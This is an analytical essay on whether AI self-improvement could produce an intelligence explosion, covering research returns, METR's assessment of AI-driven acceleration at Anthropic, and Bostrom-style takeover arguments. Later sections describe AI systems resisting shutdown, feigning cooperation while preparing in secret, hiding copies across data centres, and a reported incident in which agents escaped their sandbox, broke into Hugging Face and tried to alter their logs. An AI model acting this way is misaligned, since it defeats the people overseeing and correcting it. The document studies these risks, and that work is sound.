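Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten. The estimate from Tadepalli's preferred source is 3.2-fold a year, based on the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Used alone, it would give a return of about 1.36. He also includes Gundlach and colleagues' results, but counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, which amount to 2.6-fold over eleven years. Used alone, that figure would give a return of about 0.1 and no explosion. But those results are about the efficiency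 of training AI models, and the model of the loop requires the efficiency of running them.

The capability estimate may be too high, in a way the interval doesn't cover, because Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Some short tasks may be hard to automate. An experienced researcher might need only ten minutes to decide which of five experiments is worth a month of computing time, and in the model, that decision would have been automated long ago. If AI is bad at a few short but essential tasks like this, a longer time horizon won't remove the bottleneck.

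The model also leaves out a good deal:

- It has no experimental compute or training compute, so it can't tell us whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion.
- It counts research judgement far beyond any person's only as greater efficiency on a task, which leaves out an explosion driven by exceptionally good choices of research direction.
- It always keeps some tasks for people, so it doesn't describe what would happen if AI did everything.

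The first omission makes an explosion look easier, and the other two probably make it look harder.

### How long each round takes

The growth models treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI model can't help with research until it has been built. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the *generation time*. His main result is that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

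If every generation takes at least a month, there are at most twelve in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total at the end of the year is finite, no matter how large the improvements are. To reach infinity by some date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then, so the sum $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ has to be finite, where $T_n$ is the time taken by generation $n$.

Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total. They do if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example. The improvements then don't have to get bigger, as long as their total grows without limit. If the generations instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability stays finite at every date even though the generation time keeps falling.

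Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might improve the software around itself in seconds, but he expects these quick improvements to run out soon unless someone changes the model. A better training method takes months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

Growth could still be very fast even if each generation took some minimum time. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and the first takes six months.

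| Time taken by later generations | Capability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Halves each time, but never falls below one month | 16 times | 65,536 times |
| Halves each time without limit | Infinite | |

In the middle row, growth speeds up until the generation time reaches a month, and then capability doubles every month. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would have this general shape, with a steady exponential at human speed, then acceleration, then a much faster exponential at machine speed. Eventually the system would approach some limit and level off.

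In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a reproduction number like Yudkowsky's $k$. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. More researchers can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it. The late neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile in the same way.

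The final training run is the most obvious delay, since it can take three months or more. Better algorithms could shorten it. If they made training ten times as efficient, a company could use the same hardware either to train the same model in about nine days or to train a much better one in three months. Researchers can also improve a finished model with further training, which may take less time, so not every improvement has to take as long as the largest run.

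### How much research can happen at once

Adding researchers doesn't always speed up research. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell points out that a second copy of the same blueprint is worth nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The standard growth models assume this is always possible, even when the workforce is already in the billions.

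Suppose instead that AI research never has useful work for more than ten million researchers at a time. Better software would increase the number of artificial researchers to ten million, and progress would speed up. Extra copies would then have nothing to do, so the company would again have a workforce of fixed size, and progress would slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

A real limit would probably be less rigid. New discoveries raise new questions, so the amount of useful parallel work may grow. The artificial researchers could also become faster or more skilful instead of more numerous. If twenty discoveries each depend on the one before and each takes a week of thought, adding researchers can't shorten the twenty weeks, but researchers who think ten times as fast would need only two. They would save less time if each discovery also required a long experiment.

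### Data

Data could run short too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, automated researchers would have to keep finding or making better data, and new algorithms might matter less than the growth models imply. Some past gains can't be repeated. For example, once a company has filtered the rubbish out of its internet text, filtering it again adds little.

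The usual reply is that AI systems can make their own data, either synthetic text for other models to learn from or checked attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could help design new practice tasks of this kind. Making such data uses inference compute that automated researchers also need, so even if the supply of data is unlimited, producing it leaves less compute for research.

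This reply works best for skills with a clear test of success, and planning research isn't one of them. Ord warns that without such a test, progress may level off even with unlimited compute. A shortage of data therefore looks more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it everywhere. But it could still stop the loop if it held back a skill essential to AI research.

### Which limits would prevent an acceleration

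On fixed hardware, a shortage of experimental compute would prevent a lasting acceleration if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. A shortage of training compute would do the same if new algorithms kept needing larger runs to be useful. Acceleration would also fail to last if AI took over tasks too slowly, or if efficiency gains were too small to offset the growing difficulty of research. A strict limit on parallel work would end an acceleration after it had begun, unless the researchers kept getting faster or better. Nobody has shown that any of these conditions holds, but the evidence doesn't rule them out.

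A minimum generation time is the limit we can be most confident about, and it slows the loop the least. It rules out infinite capability by a definite date, but capability could still double every month. Training runs of fixed length would likewise delay each step without preventing the steps from getting bigger.

Companies can also loosen the limits on compute by buying more hardware. If those limits hold research back, AI progress could still accelerate, but only as fast as people or machines can build chip factories and data centres.

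## What AI's present work on AI shows

The growth models mostly describe companies in which AI does all the research. No company has reached that point, but AI already does much of the work at the leading ones, so we can ask whether their AI models are improving faster as a result. The companies supply nearly all the figures and choose which ones to publish. METR has checked some of Anthropic's figures from inside the company.

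### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone, so it doesn't save them time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 useful fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

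Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figures for August 2026:

- More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
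- None of the work was at AL5.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The models used Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't reproduce the ratings.

The index of 26 per cent is a share of the research work, not a measure of how much faster research is. By the arithmetic in Ana's report, research would be about 35 per cent faster if Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads.

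OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year.

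These agents still needed a lot of help. In the previous six months, over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so we can't credit AI with all of the increase.

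### Experiments and judgement

AI does best when somebody else sets the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

This is a large improvement at one kind of task, but Anthropic warns that it does not mean real training runs became 52 times as fast. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Cunningham and colleagues note that if code a company already uses runs at 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

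Anthropic has also tested Claude on a more open problem in AI safety, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined running time, roughly ten times the hours the two people worked. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

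Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. By our calculation, Claude's suggestions would be preferred more than half the time overall only if the researchers chose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments.

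Attempts to have AI run whole research projects have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses both in taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are too few to give a failure rate. The companies' own evidence suggests that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding which research is worth doing.

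Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from routine work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without having much judgement. The people who provide the judgement would then limit the pace of research, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

### Do people work faster?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

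People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on only some tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The programmers used the tools of early 2025, so the trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup. METR made the same objection in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its review of Anthropic's risk assessment.

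In METR's own survey in early 2026, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These answers may be too high for the same reason. They could be lower than Anthropic's partly because most respondents had weaker models, or jobs less suited to AI.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turn their requirement for self-sustaining acceleration into a condition that a company could check:

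$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes computing power as well as people. They estimate that both have grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. The last term is how much a model's ECI score rises as algorithms become more efficient. They put it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

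Nobody has measured the middle term, which is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one ECI point better. If the first ratio is 1, the middle term has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1. Counting doublings gives the same result. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points have to double research effort just to keep the pace steady.

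Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 would meet the condition if switching to it raised Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual return by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the staff survey might suggest, the return was about 9 per cent per point. The table shows the return for other gains.

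| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey range) | 2% |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 4% |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% |
| 12 times (roughly what the condition requires) | 17% |

The last row is 17 and not 15 per cent because the threshold is a logarithmic rate, which compounds to a slightly larger percentage.

The 9 per cent is probably too high, partly because people overrate their own speedup. The survey also covered only what people produce, while the condition is about all research effort, including experiments that need computers. If labour has a third of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a fourfold gain in what people produce multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the staff were rating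 Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But 9 per cent is an average, and the return may have been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points added nothing, because the models were not yet good enough to work alone, then the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain. That would put the recent return at 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

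The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite a tenfold estimate that covers all stages of training. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the fourfold survey answer would then meet it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, now that companies use so much more computing power to run AI researchers, and that would raise the threshold. METR describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

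We can also use spending to estimate the return. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an AI system one ECI point better is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of a company's research budget, a point then adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. For a point to add 15 per cent, running them would have to take up at least half of the budget, even at the 30 per cent figure. This assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. The return grows with AI researchers' share of the budget, so it could rise quickly. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in internal coding's share of its research compute, which is roughly the share that matters here.

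The available figures suggest that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but they don't rule that out for the newest models. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Has progress sped up?

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI has found one acceleration, when the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90 per cent faster. But it dates that change to April 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Since September 2024 the trend has been about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, only slightly faster than that trend.

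Naam uses this kind of evidence to object to talk of an explosion. He argues that companies have automated far more of their research, yet the rate of progress has not shown a lasting rise. Both can be true in the growth model, where a lasting rise requires AI's contribution to keep growing. Suppose AI doubles a company's research effort once, and the effort then keeps tripling each year as before. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, algorithms at first improve twice as fast as they used to, but only 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because the company has used up the easier ideas sooner.

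But the ECI is not very sensitive to faster research. Algorithms that improve threefold a year add about 7 points annually, and training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds about 10. If AI made algorithms improve 50 per cent faster, the total would rise from about 17 points a year to between 20 and 21. Only a few leading models come out each year, so a change of that size would be easy to miss.

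Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to a summary of its risk report in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, it still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

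The best outside evidence is the study mentioned earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The study found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration on the AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but cites no decisive evidence for this.

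METR's result is closer to Anthropic's earlier statements than it first appears. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, as METR estimated, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is above Anthropic's minimum of 1.5 but below 2. But METR and Anthropic disagree about how to read the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

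METR's finding is harder to reconcile with the steady ECI trend. One reason is that METR could see unreleased models. thezvi points out that people who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, since one company can speed up without making the industry's best score rise any faster.

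A doubled pace is also more than we would expect from the staff surveys. On the figures above, if growth in training compute stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before to double the pace on the ECI. Either AI is helping research more than the 15 per cent calculation suggests, or something else changed, such as Anthropic's spending on compute. Because of Anthropic's redactions, we can't tell which from the published evidence.

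METR reported finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check the finding that matters most for predicting what happens next.

### Forecasts of a larger acceleration

In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 8 per cent.

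If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Tripling that exponential growth rate would cube the yearly factor, to about 2,500-fold. If training compute still grew only 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve more than 500-fold a year instead of threefold.

The forecasters gave their answers before most of the evidence in this section existed. The pace of progress has since surprised some experts. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate of a doubling doesn't show that the 2029 threshold is close, but it is a reason to treat the forecasts of 8 and 20 per cent as out of date and probably too low.

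Anthropic's Jack Clark gives a much higher probability for a different event, a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Someone who thinks the returns to research are too low for an intelligence explosion could agree with Clark and still not expect one.

### What would settle it

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be a company whose progress kept speeding up while its staff and hardware stayed the same. The leading companies keep adding both, so we'd have to look for progress that speeds up by more than the added staff and hardware can explain, and keeps speeding up over several generations of models. A single doubling of the pace wouldn't be enough, because the speedup could fade, as in the example above.

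A company could also measure the return directly by giving a new model to some research teams at random, leaving the others with the old one and comparing their progress. A gain of more than 15 per cent per ECI point, repeated for several models in a row, would be strong evidence that the loop was sustaining itself. One trial might not detect a difference of that size, since research teams vary a great deal in how much they achieve.

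Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three kinds of data:

- How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, which requires the training compute of models released since 2024.
- How research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers.
- What share of technical advances comes from AI.

They also suggest a cheaper substitute for experiments, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, like the fourfold estimate, but they would at least be about bottlenecks.

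Anthropic has started to publish some compute figures. For example, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. But the calculation needs the share that went to running AI researchers, and companies have reasons to keep that sort of detail private. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's study. He said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

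## Whether the process or the resulting system would be hard to stop

Bostrom needs more than a fast rise to show that the resulting system would be hard to stop. He adds four steps:

1. The first project to take off gets far ahead of the others.
2. Its lead gives it a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate the world completely.
3. Its AI system has a reason to resist being stopped, almost whatever its goal is.
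4. The system has the skills to resist successfully.

### From a lead to world domination

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, sets out Bostrom's reasoning about the leading project's lead over the next, which ranged from a few months to a few years in his historical examples. If reaching superintelligence takes ten years, a rival six months behind goes through the same stages soon after the leader, and neither ever has much more power than the other. If it takes three months, the leader finishes before that rival starts.

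Grace's reading group debated whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. One member thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. We can't know who was right, but the United States did not gain control of the world in those four years.

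Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such a lead. One member of the group attributed this to different attitudes to risk. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse, but a machine that cared only about the average outcome might accept.

The group also discussed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each of which fell to a few hundred men. The Spanish had help from the diseases they brought and from large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that an AI could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

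### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and both are improving at today's pace. The leader then automates its research and improves ten times as fast, the pace reached after 17 months in Chan and colleagues' worked example. Four months later, the leader has made 40 months of progress at today's pace. If the follower hasn't sped up, it has just reached the point at which the leader automated, so it is 40 months of progress behind. Forty months is about the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026.

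The gap depends heavily on what the follower does in those four months.

| Follower's pace during the four months | Gap afterwards, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Same as today's | 40 |
| Five times today's | 24 |
| Ten times today's | 4 |

Even in the top row, the follower may not stay behind for long. If it automates its own research four months after the leader did, it can cover those 40 months of progress in four. To make its very large but brief advantage decisive, the leader would have to do something in those four months that the follower could not undo later. Disabling a rival's computers might be quick enough, but building an army of robots probably would not be, because the leader would have to build factories first.

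The example also assumes that the leader's pace jumps immediately to ten times today's. In Chan and colleagues' model, it rises gradually. By our calculation, a four-month lead over an identical company amounts to less than one doubling of software quality just after the leader automates its research. When the leader finishes its ninth doubling, the other company has finished about four and a half, so the leader's software is about 23 times as good. That gap equals about 20 months of progress at today's pace. If the returns to research are below 1, progress slows and the gap shrinks.

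Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual growth across many projects might produce a winner. If technology advanced ten to a hundred times as fast as now, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough for a project that kept its discoveries secret. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten times as fast, since a discovery that now takes four months to reach a rival would then take twelve days. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of the post's main arguments and recommended leaving the post out of a review of the year's posts. The post is therefore weak support for Bostrom, but how fast ideas leak matters to any version of the argument.

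### Diffusion and rival systems

New technologies usually spread. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's post, points out that a small group with an invention normally sells it, because an invention is worth more when more people use it. In wartime, allies share it. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, while a team with ten billion dollars would have to become about 1,000 times as productive. The largest AI companies now have budgets of at least ten billion dollars.

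One commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world, because it could aim for a small but vital part, such as the armed forces, or steal. Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant company was more likely to have its property seized than to seize everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

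Grace adds that AI systems could be far more capable than humanity without any one of them having a strategic advantage. If thousands of companies and governments each run copies for their own purposes, the copies are not a single side in a conflict. This division protects people only while the copies keep working for their separate owners.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread abilities quickly. Chan and colleagues mention that this diffusion could preserve checks on power, and they cite *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). A four-month lag is small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, it would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace.

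A copy of the model is also of limited use without computers. If OpenAI can run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, a group with an equally good open model and 1 per cent of OpenAI's computing power can run 200,000.

How much a slightly older AI would help defenders depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although human organisations may slow defenders down. Defence is harder in biology because, even if AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

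### Why a system would resist

Bostrom's third step doesn't assume that machines fear death or want power. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. His *instrumental convergence thesis* adds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. He lists five:

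- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It has the same reason to stop people from changing its goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can make exact copies of itself, keeping its goal is in a sense more basic than staying switched on. Losing one copy might not matter to the system if the others keep the same goal.

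A system with a reason to resist being switched off may still not resist. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running. If people switch it off, the goal still has a 30 per cent chance of being achieved, because somebody else may finish the job. If the system resists and fails, people scrap the whole project and the chance falls to zero. Resisting makes sense only if the system has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. A system too weak to have that chance would let people switch it off, but a strong enough system with the same goal would resist. We therefore can't infer from a weak system's cooperation that its stronger successor will cooperate. Bostrom similarly warns that a system's behaviour could change suddenly once its situation changes.

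His thesis has limits, some of which he states himself. The reason for self-preservation applies to goals that extend into the future, so a system that cared only about its current answer would have little reason to protect itself. An agent with rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. The thesis also applies to systems that pursue goals consistently, which today's language models may not do.

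In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another, which Bostrom expected, towards keeping its existing desires. These tendencies support only part of Bostrom's list. Developers also don't choose a system's goals at random, though they may fail to give it the ones they intended.

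### Six superpowers

A system needs the right skills to resist successfully. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's next chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The last column of the table gives our own suggestion for what people could do about a system that had only that superpower.

| Superpower | What the system could use it for | What people could still do |
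|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Take away its computers |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Refuse to carry out its plans |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and getting people to release it | Require approval from people it can't talk to |
| Hacking | Stealing computers and money, and escaping | Disconnect machines and restore them from backups |
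| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance | Withhold factories and materials |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest | Freeze its accounts |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could outwit any one security expert would still lack the hacking superpower unless it could also outdo all the world's security teams together, including the AI systems that work for them.

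He doesn't assume the system starts with all six superpowers. A system very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself the others, such as social skills. In his takeover scenario, the system first becomes the main force behind its own improvement and develops any superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when it is ready.

How hard the process or the resulting system would be to stop depends on how far gains in AI research carry over to other abilities, which varies a great deal among the six. A system can practise hacking on its own computers and see immediately whether an attack works. It could learn a lot about persuasion from the written record, but it can only find out whether it can change a particular official's mind by trying. Technology research may need laboratories. A self-improving system would therefore probably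 become good at hacking before it became good at the rest. While it is learning, its developers can also switch off the computers it depends on, unless it has already escaped.

### All six, or one or two?

To take over the world and keep it, a system probably needs to outrank people at most of these six tasks, or at one by so much that it soon outranks them at the others. It may need to outrank them at only one or two to survive an attempt to switch it off. MIRI quotes Anthropic's description of a danger level called ASL-4, which includes AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Doing this doesn't require being better than people at politics or engineering.

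A system that was excellent at code and security but poor at persuasion and repairs, like agent A in the earlier table, might be able to do this. People would keep much more power over such a system than over one that outranked them at everything.

| What people have | If the system outranks them at all six | If it outranks them only at AI research and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | It can get people to supply chips, or eventually make its own | It needs machines that people build and repair, but it can hide on them |
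| Electricity | It can persuade or threaten the people who run the grid | People can cut the power, but everything else on the same supply stops too |
| Legal authority | It can win over officials or help them to seize power | Courts can order companies to shut it down and freeze its money |
| Numbers | It can turn people against one another | Billions of people can do physical work that it can't |

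Cutting the power is an effective safeguard if people know which building the system is in. If there are copies in thousands of data centres around the world, people would have to find them all or shut down machines that hospitals and banks depend on. The system could survive without being stronger than civilisation, as long as removing it would do more harm than people were willing to accept.

The reading group considered a system that was superb at trading shares and nothing else. One member worried that it could gather trillions of dollars, giving its owners great power. Another replied that before that happened, the world would shut the stock markets and require anyone buying shares to sign on paper in person. The reply shows how people can defeat a system with a single superpower by closing the one channel it works through. But they would have to notice in time and agree to do it, and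 a trading system inside an ordinary investment fund might not look unusual until it had made a great deal of money.

Even a system with no unusual skill can be hard to stop if people rely on it. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize power. Officials who want to keep that power would then protect the system.

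The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best real evidence about systems of uneven ability. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly cut off from the others. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated, left their assigned environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI's models at the time were far from outranking people at everything, since even the later GPT-6 still fails at some debugging.

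The incident shows that a system can get past some barriers long before it is better than us overall. It doesn't show that the agents could have survived a determined attempt to switch them off, or that they would have tried to. Chan and colleagues say that more capable systems might be able to form networks of agents that keep running outside their makers' computers.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the most uncompromising case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. *The problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), an essay they wrote with other MIRI staff, argues that AI won't stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals,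 and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. It concludes that building a superintelligence would be lethally dangerous, but that governments could still prevent a catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which an AI secretly releases a cancer-causing virus because it expects people to turn to it for cures. They don't predict this particular plot, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out. They think the most intelligent party in a conflict will have many ways to win, including some that no person would think of. Bostrom distrusts physical and technical restraints for the same reason, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his book's argument.

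Chess partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. A beginner can't say how a grandmaster will win, but can be sure of losing. However, chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen will usually lose to a strong club player. In a conflict with a new AI system, people would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations and chip factories. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the gap in ability would be much larger than the gap between a grandmaster and a club player. That may be true, but it depends on how far the intelligence explosion goes and whether it improves the skills that matter in the conflict.

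Lawfare's reviewer calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat us, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third matters because people may learn from weaker systems that misbehave.

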